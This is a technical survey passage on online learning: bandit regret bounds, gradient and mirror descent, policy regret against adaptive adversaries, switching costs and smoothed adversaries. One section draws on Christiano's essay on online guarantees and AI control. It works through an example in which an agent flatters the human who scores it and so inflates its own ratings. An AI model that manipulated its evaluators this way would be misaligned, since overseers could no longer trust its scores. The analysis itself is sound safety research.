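No bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times $\sqrt{TK}$. In the standard argument, every arm has a loss with probability $1/2$ in each round, except for one arm, unknown to the learner, whose probability is $1/2 - \varepsilon$. Detecting this difference takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of an arm. If the learner divides its rounds evenly, each arm gets $T/K$ tries, so an advantage of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ is too small to detect. Missing the better arm adds about $\sqrt{K/T}$ to the regret in each of $T$ rounds, or $\sqrt{TK}$ altogether. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the undetectable advantage is about 0.03 and $\sqrt{TK}$ is about 316, though the constant in the bound is smaller than 1.

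Exp3's bound is larger than this by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed that factor in 2009 with an algorithm called INF, and *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2013) gave a much simpler proof. INF and the algorithms based on it replace Hedge's exponential with a function that falls more slowly as losses accumulate, so bad arms keep more of their probability than they would under Exp3. In one version, an arm's probability is proportional to $1/(\hat L_i + c)^2$, where $\hat L_i$ is the arm's total estimated loss and $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The gain is mostly theoretical when there are few arms. Orabona's proof gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2TK}$, which is about 894 for 10 arms and is smaller than Exp3's bound only when there are at least 55 arms.

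A worst-case guarantee would be less attractive if the learner had to do badly on easy data to get it. When each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, specialized algorithms have regret that grows only with $\ln T$. It was long unclear whether one algorithm could have the best possible guarantee in both cases. *Tsallis-INF* (2018), by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin, showed that a version of INF can, without knowing which kind of data it faces. On any table of losses, its regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{TK}$. On random data with a single best arm, it is at most a constant times $\sum_i (1+\ln T)/\Delta_i$, where the sum runs over the other arms and $\Delta_i$ is how much worse arm $i$ is on average. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, $\sqrt T$ grows tenfold, while $1 + \ln T$ grows by less than half. The proof bounds regret by a quantity that depends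 on how often the learner picks the other arms. On random data the learner gradually settles on the best arm, so this quantity shrinks and the bound improves. Orabona's book uses a simpler proof from 2025 with much larger constants. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, its bound allows regret of up to 9,600, which is almost no guarantee, so the result is mainly about the rate of growth.

### When one observation reveals several losses

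The lower bound assumes that the loss of one arm reveals nothing about the others, but in many practical problems it reveals something. Lee and colleagues study a language model that answers a question if a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". The learner chooses the threshold. A user then marks the answer as good or bad, and the user may be an adversary who reacts to earlier answers. Each possible threshold is an arm, so with 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 questions, Exp3's regret bound is about 11,750, which is useless because regret can't exceed 10,000.

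But if the model answers a question, it would have given the same answer under every lower threshold, so the user's verdict reveals the loss for those thresholds too. If it declines, it would also have declined under every higher threshold, and the loss for declining doesn't depend on the user. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate losses for the whole group and divide by the group's total probability. In the proof for Exp3, this replaces the factor $K$ with 2, because the thresholds fall into two groups and the probabilities within each group, divided by the group's total, sum to 1. The simple calculation then gives $\sqrt{4T\ln K}$, or about 526. Lee and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for their algorithm, which is based on Exp3-IX. The learner's regret therefore grows as slowly as with full feedback, even though it receives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers.

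Lee and colleagues also convert regret into a limit on wrong answers. If the designer allows, say, 10 percent of the model's answers to be wrong, the number of wrong answers exceeds this allowance by at most about $\sqrt T$ plus the regret. A model that always declined would satisfy this too, so they also measured how often the model answers. In tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on two sets of trivia and search questions, including some with adversarial data, the method kept the error rate near its target while answering at a competitive rate.

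### Online gradient descent

For continuous choices, the usual framework is online convex optimization. In round $t$ the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set $\mathcal V$, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The environment then reveals a convex loss function $\ell_t$, and the learner incurs loss $\ell_t(x_t)$. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in $\mathcal V$. The experts problem is a special case in which each point assigns the experts nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For a spam filter, a point is a list of word weights.

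The adversary needs some limits here. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, notes that if losses could have any size, the adversary could make the first loss enormous and later ones tiny, and the learner would never recover from its first choice. And if the set of choices were infinite and unstructured, the adversary could assign a high loss to every point the learner picks and zero to others. Thresholds on an interval had this problem because moving the cutoff slightly could change the loss from 0 to 1. A convex function with a limited slope can't change that abruptly.

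Following whichever choice has done best so far also fails with a continuum of choices, as it did with two experts. In an example from Orabona, the learner picks a number between −1 and 1. The first loss is $-0.5x$, and after that the losses alternate between $x$ and $-x$. After each round, the best point so far is the end of the interval that does worst in the next round. The learner therefore has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while staying at 0 would have given no loss at all.

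Online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2003, avoids this by moving only a little each time. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $\ell_t$ at $x_t$, the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and whose length is the slope in that direction. The learner takes a small step the other way,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal V}(x_t - \eta g_t),$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal V}$ moves a point that has left the set back to the nearest point inside it. In the example above, a learner that starts at 0 with $\eta = 0.02$ just moves back and forth between 0.01 and −0.01. After 10,000 rounds its regret is about 100, rather than about 10,000.

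The proof follows the distance between the learner and a fixed competitor $u$ in $\mathcal V$. Moving back into a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-\eta g_t-u\|^2 = \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(x_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

A convex function never lies below its tangent, which gives

$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u) \le g_t\cdot(x_t-u).$$

Together, the two inequalities yield

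$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u) \le \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

If the learner does much worse than $u$ in some round, the gradient must point away from $u$, and the step brings the learner closer to $u$. It can't keep getting closer forever. When we add up all $T$ rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two points in $\mathcal V$ and $G$ the largest possible length of a gradient. Then

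$$R_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2},$$

and with $\eta = D/(G\sqrt T)$,

$$R_T \le DG\sqrt T.$$

For $D = 2$, $G = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the step size is 0.02 and regret is at most 200, or 0.02 per round. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) notes that this guarantee is the best possible for general convex losses, up to a constant.

The learner is deterministic, and the proof doesn't depend on when the adversary chooses $\ell_t$, so the bound holds even if the adversary sees $x_t$ first. The earlier result that an adversary can defeat any deterministic rule for picking one expert doesn't apply here, because a learner that may divide its stake chooses from a convex set, and a list of separate experts isn't convex. Randomizing has the same effect on the expected loss, because the probabilities form a convex set.

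### Where the proof needs convexity

The proof uses the convexity of the losses in only one line, where it replaces each loss with its tangent. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, starts from the same observation that a learner with a regret bound for linear losses also has one for convex losses. Without convexity, this step fails. Suppose the loss has two valleys, with minimum losses of 0.5 and 0. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the higher valley, so a learner that starts there never moves. It incurs a loss of 0.5 in every round while the best point has a loss of 0, so its regret is linear in $T$.

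The loss of a neural network isn't convex as a function of its weights. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs, and averaging the two sets of weights usually gives a worse network. If the loss were convex, the average would be at least as good as the originals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover neural network training, although the training uses essentially the same update. Whether such networks come close to the bound in practice is an empirical question. Even for convex losses, good practical performance doesn't settle the worst case. Orabona's example is Adam, one of the most popular methods for training neural networks. Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that it fails on particular sequences of losses.

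The proof also needs gradients of limited length, to bound the term $\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$. This condition can fail in investing, where the loss may be minus the logarithm of the day's return. A portfolio can lose nearly everything in a day, so neither the loss nor the length of its gradient has an upper limit. A Hedge-like method still works if every stock's daily return stays within a known range. For two stocks that at worst halve and at best double in a day, its regret bound after 10,000 days is about 471.

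The universal portfolio method does much better and needs no such range. It competes with all strategies that restore the same proportions every day, such as half in each stock. In effect, the investor splits the starting money evenly among these strategies and lets each one run. With two stocks, the investor ends up with at least $1/(T+1)$ of the best strategy's wealth after $T$ days, so regret measured in log wealth is at most $\ln(T+1)$, or 9.2 after 10,000 days. Limited gradients are therefore a requirement of the earlier proof, and a method that uses the exact shape of the loss can sometimes do without them.

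### Why more curvature helps

The bound also improves if the losses are strongly convex, which means that they curve upward from every tangent by at least a fixed amount. Formally, for some $\mu > 0$,

$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u) \le g_t\cdot(x_t-u) - \frac{\mu}{2}\|x_t-u\|^2.$$

The learner now uses a shrinking step size, $\eta_t = 1/(\mu t)$. Smaller steps normally cause a problem, because the distances in the proof no longer cancel. Here, the extra term $-\frac{\mu}{2}\|x_t-u\|^2$ removes exactly what is left over. Only the cost of the steps themselves remains, which is at most $G^2/(2\mu t)$ in round $t$. Since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/T$ is at most $1 + \ln T$,

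$$R_T \le \frac{G^2}{2\mu}(1+\ln T).$$

Orabona's guessing game, where the loss is the squared error on a number between 0 and 1, has $\mu = 2$ and $G = 2$. Its bound is $1 + \ln T$, about 10.2 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 200 from the general formula. With this step size, gradient descent moves the guess $1/t$ of the way toward the latest number in each round, so after the first round it matches the familiar strategy of guessing the average of all past numbers. The earlier bound, $4 + 4\ln T$, was four times as large.

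A logarithmic bound isn't always better in practice. If the losses are barely curved, with $\mu = 0.001$ and $G = 1$, the logarithmic bound after 10,000 rounds is about 5,100. With $D = 2$, the ordinary bound is only 200, and it stays smaller until the game gets very long.

### Hedge as gradient descent in another geometry

Hedge multiplies weights and gradient descent subtracts gradients, but they are two cases of one method, mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed for ordinary optimization. Another way to write the gradient step is

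$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x\in\mathcal V}\left\{\eta\, g_t\cdot x + \tfrac12\|x-x_t\|^2\right\}.$$

The learner looks for a point with a low loss, according to the latest gradient, that is also close to its current point. Mirror descent allows other measures of closeness. When the points are probabilities over $N$ experts, a natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i x(i)\ln\frac{x(i)}{x_t(i)}$, which measures how different two distributions are. Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant $c$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

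$$\eta\,\ell_t(i) + \ln\frac{x(i)}{x_t(i)} + 1 + c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{t+1}(i) \propto x_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

This is exactly Hedge. Exp3 is the same method with estimated losses, and Tsallis-INF uses yet another measure of closeness.

The choice of geometry can change the regret bound a lot. With 1,000 experts whose losses lie between 0 and 1, the gradient can be as long as $\sqrt{1000}$, and two distributions are at most $\sqrt2$ apart. After 10,000 rounds, gradient descent then has a bound of about 4,470, while Hedge's is 186. But if only one expert has a nonzero loss in each round, the gradient's length is at most 1 and gradient descent's bound drops to 141, below Hedge's.

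Hedge can also be the wrong choice when experts share components. In network routing, for example, each route is a combination of links, and its delay is the sum of the delays on those links. Treating every route as a separate expert ignores the links that routes share. For some problems of this kind, in which each choice uses a fixed share of $d$ components, Audibert and colleagues prove that Hedge's worst-case regret is at least $0.01\,d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for any learning rate. Mirror descent on the components achieves regret of order $d\sqrt T$.

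*On the Universality of Online Mirror Descent* (2011) proves that some version of mirror descent is nearly optimal for every learnable problem in a broad class of convex problems, but the designer still has to find the right geometry.

### Choosing the step size

The bound $DG\sqrt T$ assumes that the designer knows $D$, $G$ and $T$ in advance. It isn't hard to do without the last two. If the learner sets its step size from the gradients it has seen so far, Orabona proves that

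$$R_T \le D\sqrt{2\sum_t\|g_t\|^2}.$$

This is only $\sqrt2$ times the best bound a fixed step size could have given if all the gradients were known in advance. It also adapts to easy data. If $D = 2$ and every gradient has length 0.1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 28 instead of 200.

Not knowing $D$ is harder, especially when $\mathcal V$ is unbounded and the best point may be very far away. The June 2026 edition of Orabona's textbook includes a solution that treats step sizes as experts. The learner runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size and twice the range of the one before, and combines them with an algorithm related to Hedge that can handle losses of very different scales. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough. The regret grows in proportion to the competitor's distance, as it would if the learner had roughly known that distance in advance,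 apart from an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ that no algorithm can avoid. Orabona considers this construction mostly of theoretical interest and prefers "parameter-free" algorithms, which have no step size to tune. They come from strategies for betting on a coin, where a guarantee on how much money the gambler ends up with translates into a limit on the learner's regret. In the foreword to the same edition, Cesa-Bianchi calls such algorithms one of the most active areas of research in online learning.

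## What if the adversary reacts to the learner?

The bandit bounds above assume an oblivious adversary, whose losses would be the same whatever the learner did. But many environments react to the learner. For example, a rival firm may answer a price cut with its own, and drivers change their routes when a navigation app redirects traffic. Theorists model such cases with an adaptive adversary, which may choose each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices.

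Hedge's regret bound still holds against an adaptive adversary, since the proof never uses where the losses come from. But the bound means much less. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show why by writing the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$, a function of all the learner's choices so far. Ordinary regret is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y).$$

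In the second sum, the competitor plays $y$, but the environment still reacts to the learner's actual history. This makes no difference against an oblivious adversary, because $f_t$ depends only on the current choice. Against an adaptive adversary, the second sum may be a loss that no strategy could have had.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds against an opponent, and in each round both either cooperate or defect. The learner's losses are:

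| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.25 | 1 |
| Learner defects | 0 | 0.75 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects has no loss in the first round and a loss of 0.75 in each of the other 99, for a total of 74.25. Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, always cooperating would have given a loss of $0.25 + 99 = 99.25$. Defecting was the best fixed action, so the learner has zero regret.

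But a learner that really had cooperated throughout would have met a cooperating opponent, and its total loss would have been 25.

Low ordinary regret even forces the learner into the bad outcome. Whatever the opponent does in a round, the learner's loss is 0.25 lower if it defects than if it cooperates, so its ordinary regret is exactly 0.25 times the number of rounds in which it cooperates. A learner with sublinear regret must therefore defect in almost every round, and against tit-for-tat its average loss then approaches 0.75. The same thing happens when both players are learners. In a version of the game from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), two players who minimize ordinary regret end up with a utility of 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6.

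Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret instead, which compares the learner with what would have happened had it followed the other strategy from the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

For a randomized learner, the first sum is an expectation. The learner that always defects has a policy regret of $74.25 - 25 = 49.25$. The learner that always cooperates has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 25, so low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret in this game. This answers a question from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

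A learner can also keep its ordinary regret low by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it. Suppose some action always causes the environment to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but its regret stays bounded because every competitor in the second sum incurs the same losses.

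### Unlimited memory makes the problem impossible

Policy regret is a better measure, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary. To see why, suppose there are two arms, and let A be one that the learner picks in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it gives both arms a loss of 1 if the learner started with A, and a loss of 0 otherwise.

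The learner's expected loss is at least $(T-1)/2$, while playing B from the start would have incurred zero loss. Its ordinary regret is zero because the two arms have the same loss in each round. Full feedback wouldn't help, because the learner's first choice is irreversible and comes before it has seen anything.

A reactive environment can also hurt a particular algorithm in more ordinary ways. If the adversary simulates Exp3 and sets each arm's loss to the probability that Exp3 will pick it, Exp3 drifts toward picking all arms equally often, and its total loss grows linearly with the number of rounds. A learner that stuck to any one arm would have only sublinear total loss.

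### What bounded memory restores

Positive results need some limit on how the adversary reacts, and Arora and colleagues limit its memory. Against an $m$-memory-bounded adversary, the loss depends only on the learner's current and previous $m$ choices. An oblivious adversary has $m = 0$ and tit-for-tat has $m = 1$.

They then convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds.
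2. At the start of each batch, ask the bandit algorithm for an arm and play that arm for the whole batch.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the batch had been a single round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a batch of ten rounds is long enough for the opponent's response to affect the learner's average loss. Cooperating for ten rounds gives an average loss of 0.25, or 0.325 if the learner defected in the previous batch. Defecting for ten rounds gives 0.75, or 0.675 after a batch of cooperation, so the algorithm now correctly favors cooperation.

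If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and the batches are longer than the adversary's memory, policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term counts each mistake $\tau$ times, since the algorithm repeats every choice for a whole batch. The second covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous batch. The third covers any rounds left over at the end. For Exp3, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

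With two arms, $m = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, batches of ten give a bound of about 2,000. That guarantee is weak, but it is well below the policy regret of about 5,000 from always defecting against tit-for-tat. Over a million rounds, with batches of 47, the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. If the adversary's memory increases to $m = 100$, the best batches last about 1,600 rounds, and the bound over a million rounds rises to about 0.19 per round.

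Bounded memory is also a stronger assumption than it may seem. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It looks back just one round, but a single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because it keeps responding to its own last defection. The memory limit in Arora and colleagues' theorem applies to the learner's past choices, and this opponent's moves can depend on a choice from thousands of rounds ago. Liu and colleagues prove that in repeated games, limiting players to the last few rounds may not be enough for sublinear regret, because players can use their own recent moves to carry information forward. They use a stricter condition, under which changing older rounds can alter the probability of a move only by a factor that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of unchanged recent rounds grows. The opponent above and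 strict tit-for-tat both violate this condition, since one defection changes their probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

Another approach is to limit the size of the reaction. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the adversary unlimited memory, as long as the learner's history changes the losses by at most order $\sqrt T$ in total.

### The price of switching

For bandit learners, the rate of $T^{2/3}$ is almost the best possible, even when the adversary's reaction is very mild. Suppose the losses are fixed in advance, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes arms. The adversary then has a memory of one round, because the total loss in each round depends on the current arm and the previous one. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) prove in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that regret with $K$ arms must grow at least as fast as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log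 T$ in this setting. With full feedback, known algorithms keep regret of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ despite this extra loss.

In the lower-bound construction for bandits with switching costs, all arms share one randomly drifting loss, except that the best arm's loss is always lower by a gap $\varepsilon$ of roughly $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays on one arm observes the drift but can't tell whether its losses include the gap. It gets information about the gap only by comparing losses from before and after a switch, and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2 = T^{2/3}$ switches to detect it. If it switches that often, its switching costs are on the order of $T^{2/3}$. If it switches less, it will often miss the best arm, which adds about $\varepsilon T = T^{2/3}$ to its regret.

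Dekel and colleagues make the drift in round $t$ a small random step away from its value in an earlier round. To find that earlier round, they change the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0. Round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then the start. In a game of 10,000 rounds, no value is more than 14 steps from the start, so the losses rarely leave the range from 0 to 1. With an ordinary random walk, the losses would wander outside that range. If the drift were independent noise, the learner could stay on each arm for a long time, average the noise away and find the best arm with only a few switches.

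The constant in this lower bound is tiny. For two arms and 10,000 rounds it guarantees a regret of less than 1, so the result is about the rate of growth. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate up to a constant, which for long games is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Playing one arm throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches up to four times at random moments within a batch and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch. All of this assumes that the adversary fixes the losses in advance. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) notes that an adversary that reacts to the learner can force linear regret on any algorithm when switching arms adds to the learner's loss.

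### When ignoring the reaction is useful

So far, the blindness of ordinary regret to the environment's response has been a defect. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2015, treats it as a possible advantage. An agent receives an input $x$, chooses an output $y$, and is then told a payoff function $f$ that scores every output it could have chosen. The function may come from a human user, and the agent's output may have affected the user's judgment before the scoring. Christiano distinguishes two guarantees:

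- For any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class.
- For any fixed sequence of inputs and maps from outputs to payoff functions, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class.

An agent built for the first guarantee predicts how the user will score each output and picks the one with the highest predicted score. An agent built for the second also predicts how each output would change the scoring, and takes that into account when choosing. Christiano writes that guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain and seem "more useful for AI control".

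The essay doesn't argue for this preference, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose an honest answer always scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one under the same payoff function, but flattery makes the user more generous, which raises all scores by 0.2. If an honest answer scores 0.7 without flattery, a flattering answer scores 0.8, and an honest answer would have scored 0.9 from the flattered user.

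Under the first guarantee, honesty is better by 0.1 whichever function applies, and Hedge would shift its weight to honesty. Under the second, flattery is better, 0.8 to 0.7. This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, where a learner that ignores its influence on the opponent ends up with a loss of 74.25. Here, the learner ignores its influence on the person who is supposed to judge it.

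I don't think the first guarantee rules out manipulation, though. It gives the agent no credit for changing the payoff function, but it doesn't penalize such changes either. An agent that makes every option score badly can still have low ordinary regret, as in Arora and colleagues' cheating example.

### Smoothed adversaries

Another way to weaken the adversary is to limit its precision. The adversary that defeats every learner on threshold functions has to keep placing points in the shrinking interval where the cutoff might lie. A smoothed adversary can't do this reliably, because it chooses only a distribution from which each point is drawn at random. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) calls a distribution $\sigma$-smooth if its density never exceeds $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution. After 20 halvings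 the interval is about $10^{-6}$ wide, so with $\sigma = 0.01$ a point lands in it with probability at most $10^{-4}$.

The distributions may still depend on everything that has happened so far, so the points are no longer independent, which makes the proof difficult. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty solved this in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) by placing the adversary's points inside a larger set of independent uniform points. In one version of this idea, we draw $k$ uniform points each round and accept each point $z$ with probability $\sigma p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the adversary's density relative to the uniform one. The first accepted point has exactly the distribution that the adversary chose. The probability that all $k$ points are rejected is $(1-\sigma)^k$, so for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, $k = 1{,}382$ is enough to keep the chance of a failure in any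 round below 1 percent overall. If no round fails, the adversary's 10,000 points all lie among about 13.8 million independent uniform points.

This makes thresholds learnable. If the learner runs Hedge on 100 million evenly spaced cutoffs, its regret against them is at most about 303. Any other cutoff lies in a gap between two of these, and it disagrees with either neighbor only on points that land in that gap. Even among the 13.8 million uniform points, more than seven almost never land in the same gap. So with probability about 99 percent, regret against all thresholds is at most about 310, whereas without smoothing the adversary can force an average of 5,000.

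In general, regret is of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\sigma)}$ for long games, up to logarithmic factors in $T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Learning against a smoothed adversary is thus nearly as easy as learning from independent samples. Making the adversary more precise by reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the main term by a factor of only about 1.7.

However, the learner needs to know the base distribution, which was uniform in this example. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) studies prediction with squared loss when the base distribution is unknown. Regret is still sublinear, but it grows like $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, and the paper proves a nearly matching lower bound for linear predictors. For $\sigma = 0.01$, the factor that depends on $\sigma$ is 10, compared with about 2 when the base distribution is known. The algorithm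 runs Hedge on $(2T+1)^T$ experts, which is too many to run in practice, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

Smoothness is only one possible restriction on the adversary. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) let the designer restrict the adversary to any set of distributions, and work out which sets allow sublinear regret. For some function classes, some sets allow learning against an oblivious adversary but not an adaptive one. For linear classifiers, the same sets are learnable against both, and one algorithm succeeds on all of them without knowing which set it faces.

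These are all bounds on ordinary regret, and smoothing does little to limit policy regret. Even with perfectly smooth points, an adversary could toss a coin for every later label if the learner's first prediction was 1, and otherwise label every point by a fixed threshold. The first prediction would then determine how well the learner could do in all later rounds.

### Imprecise models

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) changes both the adversary and the benchmark. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behavior is harder to predict and may depend on what the robot did earlier. A model in this framework therefore assigns each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the environment may use the whole history to pick any distribution from $M(a)$.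 The learner starts with a class of such models and doesn't know which are true.

In terms of losses, the value of a model is the smallest expected loss that it guarantees,

$$v(M) = \min_a \max_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{loss}],$$

and regret is the learner's expected total loss minus $T\,v(M)$, in the worst environment that a true model $M$ allows. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had described an earlier version as a zero-sum game, with regret measured against the value of the game. The benchmark no longer asks how the environment would have responded to another action, because $v(M)$ already covers every response that the model allows. Appel and Kosoy also had a technical reason to give up the best action in hindsight. In some problems of this kind, regret against that action must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

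The prisoner's dilemma shows a strength and a weakness of this benchmark. Suppose each decision is a plan for ten rounds and the class contains two models. The first allows the opponent to do anything, so the best guaranteed loss is 0.75 per round, achieved by defecting. Under the second, cooperating for ten rounds gives an average loss of at most 0.325 per round, whatever happened before. Both models are true of tit-for-tat, so a learner with low regret against every true model must get its average loss down to about 0.325. Only the first model is true of the unforgiving opponent. The benchmark then rises to 0.75, and a learner that always defects meets it, even though always cooperating would have given a loss of 0.25 per round. The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't apply here because the benchmark is easier to meet.

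Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which models are true by running a kind of prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who reliably profits if the model is true and the market's predictions keep falling outside the set the model allows. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so this can't go on for long. With 1,000 models, the total prediction error relative to a true model, measured by a squared distance between distributions, stays below about 12.2 with 99 percent probability, however many rounds the game lasts. The learner uses these predictions to choose actions that either have a low expected loss or help tell the models apart. For two standard problem families, this gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

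Smoothed adversaries fit into this framework because the $\sigma$-smooth distributions form a convex set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out two differences. A learner in the smoothed setting usually knows the set in advance, whereas here the learner has to learn it. But the learner in the smoothed setting competes with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is harder than competing with a worst-case value.

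The guarantee still requires at least one model in the class to be true. This is much weaker than requiring an exact probability for everything the people around the robot might do, because a true model may leave most of their behavior unspecified. But the more it leaves unspecified, the higher the loss $v(M)$ that the learner can have without any regret.

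## Why does the theory put the adversary outside the learner?

The adversaries described so far differ in memory, precision and freedom, but they all choose losses, inputs or other people's reactions, and none can alter the learner's rule. Researchers in several fields arrived at this setup more or less independently while trying to drop assumptions about data that they couldn't justify.

### Dropping assumptions about the data

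According to *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, classical statistics assumes that a sequence comes from a stationary random process, one whose statistical properties stay the same over time. The forecaster estimates those properties from the past and derives a prediction rule from them. Foster and Vohra's *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem* surveys what is possible without this assumption, when someone must decide before having any knowledge, "even probabilistic", of the state of the world.

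Game theorists got there first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can randomize so as to secure a certain average payoff against any opponent. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, extended this to games that pay out a list of numbers in each round. A regret guarantee follows if the list contains the learner's regret against each expert. The learner follows each expert with probability proportional to $R^+(i)$, which is the regret against that expert so far, or 0 if the learner has done better than the expert. With these probabilities, the cross terms in the expansion of the squares cancel, and

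$$\sum_i R_t^+(i)^2 \le \sum_i R_{t-1}^+(i)^2 + N.$$

After $T$ rounds, the regret against any single expert is at most $\sqrt{TN}$. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 3,160, far above Hedge's 186, but the bound is sublinear in $T$ and requires no assumptions about the opponent.

James Hannan's 1957 strategy is closer to ordinary forecasting. The player keeps a record of the opponent's past moves, smooths it with random noise, and plays the best reply to the result. Hannan's player uses this record where a Bayesian player would need a prior belief about the opponent. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) report in *A Conversation with James Hannan* that Hannan had been an Army weather forecaster in the Second World War. Forecasters at the time sometimes searched old records for days that resembled the current one and predicted whatever had usually followed. Hannan agreed when asked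 whether this was something like playing against the past. The 1957 paper was so cryptic that few people besides Hannan's students knew its results until online learning researchers rediscovered them in the 1990s.

Information theorists wanted to compress a file without knowing what kind of source had produced it. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel showed how to compress any individual sequence almost as well as the best finite-memory machine. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, did the same for predicting the next bit. The learner only has to exploit the past as well as some finite-memory competitor could. They admit that a guarantee for every sequence may seem surprising, since the future of an arbitrary sequence need not depend on its past, but if the past is useless, the competitors do badly too.

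Always predicting the more common bit fails here for the same reason as following the best expert so far. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., a learner that predicts this way and tosses a coin at every tie gets 75 percent of the bits wrong, while always guessing the same bit gets 50 percent wrong. Feder and colleagues solve this by moving the learner's probabilities gradually toward one half as the counts of 0s and 1s approach each other. According to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, their method is a Hannan strategy that its inventors didn't recognize as one.

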